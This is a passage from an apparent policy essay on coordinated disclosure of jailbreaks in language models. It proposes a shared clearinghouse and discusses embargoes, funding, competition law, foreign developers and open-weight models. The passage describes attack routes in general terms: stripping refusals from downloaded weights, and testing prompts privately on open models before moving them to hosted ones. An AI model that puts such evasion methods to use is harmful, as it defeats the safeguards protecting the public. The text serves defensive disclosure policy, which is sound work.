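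A clearinghouse could also learn things that no single developer or finder can. If three people reported the same technique in a month, it would know that the technique was unlikely to stay secret and could shorten the embargo. Its records would eventually show how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, which nobody has yet measured. And it could tell a finder who was thinking of publishing that others had found the same technique and were waiting to publish.

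**The most serious objection to a clearinghouse is that it would collect dangerous material in one place.** Longpre and colleagues warn that centralising flaw reports creates a target for attackers who want unpatched vulnerabilities. A thief who broke into one developer's files might get jailbreaks for that company's models, but the clearinghouse would hold jailbreaks for every developer's models, along with severity ratings that identify the most serious ones.

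The clearinghouse could avoid this by passing on encrypted reports that only the developers can open, but then it couldn't grade them or spot duplicates. A workable compromise would be to let graders read a prompt on an isolated computer and delete it once every affected developer has reproduced the result. The clearinghouse would keep the hash, the rating, the dates and a general description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest it host shared datasets for training classifiers. Those would have to remain available much longer, so starting without them would be safer.

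Developers would also have to agree to take part. The clearinghouse could send a report to a company that hadn't joined, but that company would not have promised to keep the embargo, protect the finder or build a fix. The clearinghouse could gain some leverage by announcing, on a schedule like CERT/CC's, that a developer had not responded, without releasing the method.

Telling governments at the same time as developers may make companies less willing to join. The Forum's 2026 brief argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. The Forum's members have an interest in making this argument because they would be the ones regulated, but the Fable 5 suspension makes the fear understandable. A sensible rule would be to tell government testers such as AISI and CAISI immediately, because they can help grade the jailbreak, and to tell officials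 with power over the product once it has been graded. If attackers are already using the technique, everyone should hear immediately.

Funding creates another conflict of interest, because developers who pay for the clearinghouse could threaten to leave when they dislike a grade. To reduce this risk, they could commit to fixed payments for several years, whatever grades their models receive. Government funding is also risky because a sponsor can change the arrangement, as CISA did when it took over the system that CERT/CC had hosted. The clearinghouse should also send reports to developers that don't pay, because withholding a report would endanger people who could be harmed with the help of a vulnerable model.

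The reward would also have to be competitive. A finder with one biology jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT could collect a combined $85,000 at most from Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties, if both programmes accepted her and their NDAs allowed it. A pooled bounty of $40,000 would give her a good reason to avoid the clearinghouse.

Developers need to take some care over competition law because they are rivals. Information about a jailbreak can be commercially valuable, for instance to a salesperson who wants to tell a customer that a competitor's model is unsafe. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, and its limits on how recipients use information help with both. A clearinghouse could adopt the same limits and keep discussions to the jailbreak, the fix and the date of disclosure. Competitors would find it much harder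 to defend an agreement to delay a new model.

Foreign developers are probably the hardest to include. A technique that works on American models may also work on Chinese ones, and if those companies aren't told, attackers could keep using it on their models. But a Chinese company may have to tell its government about the flaw, and it might not trust a clearinghouse that reports to the US government. The clearinghouse could follow Microsoft's practice by waiting until the other developers have fixes and then sending such a company only a general description. It could add a working prompt if the company can explain what its staff may have to pass on.

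### Open-weight models

If developer C has released its model's weights for anyone to download, it can still fix the version it runs on its own computers and train the next release to resist the technique, but it can't fix the copies people already have. An agreement to keep the method secret "until everyone has fixed it" would therefore never expire. The embargo should instead end when the hosted versions are fixed, with an extension if C is about to release a new model.

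The case for keeping an unfixable flaw secret is often weaker than it seems. A skilled attacker who has the weights can remove the trained refusals anyway, and may be able to download a version with them already removed. That attacker gains almost nothing from a jailbreak. A novice who can only type prompts into a ready-made copy gains more, as does someone using a hosted version with extra safeguards.

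A jailbreak found on an open-weight model may do more damage on hosted models. An attacker can practise on an open-weight model as often as he likes without any company seeing his prompts, then try the successful ones on a hosted model. A researcher who publishes a method for Llama may therefore also be publishing one for ChatGPT. Before releasing anything, she should test the method on the leading hosted models and treat it as a cross-model jailbreak if it works there.

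Several organisations can still use a report about an open-weight model, although they need different parts of it.

| Recipient | What it can still do | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Fix its hosted version and prepare the next release | The method and a working prompt |
| Cloud companies that run the model | Add a classifier to the copies they control | The class of weakness, and test prompts if they are building the classifier |
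| Sites that offer the model for download | Add a warning, point users to a newer version and contact people who have posted modified copies | The affected versions and a general description |
| Developers of other affected models | Fix their own models | The method and a working prompt |
| Government testers | Assess what anyone with a copy can now do | Test results, with harmful answers only for the specialists who judge them |

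FLARE-AI lists model-hosting sites among its possible recipients, which is useful because the original developer may not know who has modified its model. Removing a model from one of these sites would make it harder to find but would not affect existing copies.

The most important part of the report for the developer may be how dangerous the answers were. If a jailbroken model gives accurate help with a biological weapon, blocking one prompt in the next version won't solve the problem, because users can remove that version's safeguards too. The developer could take the dangerous material out of the training data, or keep the next model on its own servers. It has to decide before it releases the weights, so a finder who knows that a new version is coming should report immediately, even if her account of the method is incomplete.
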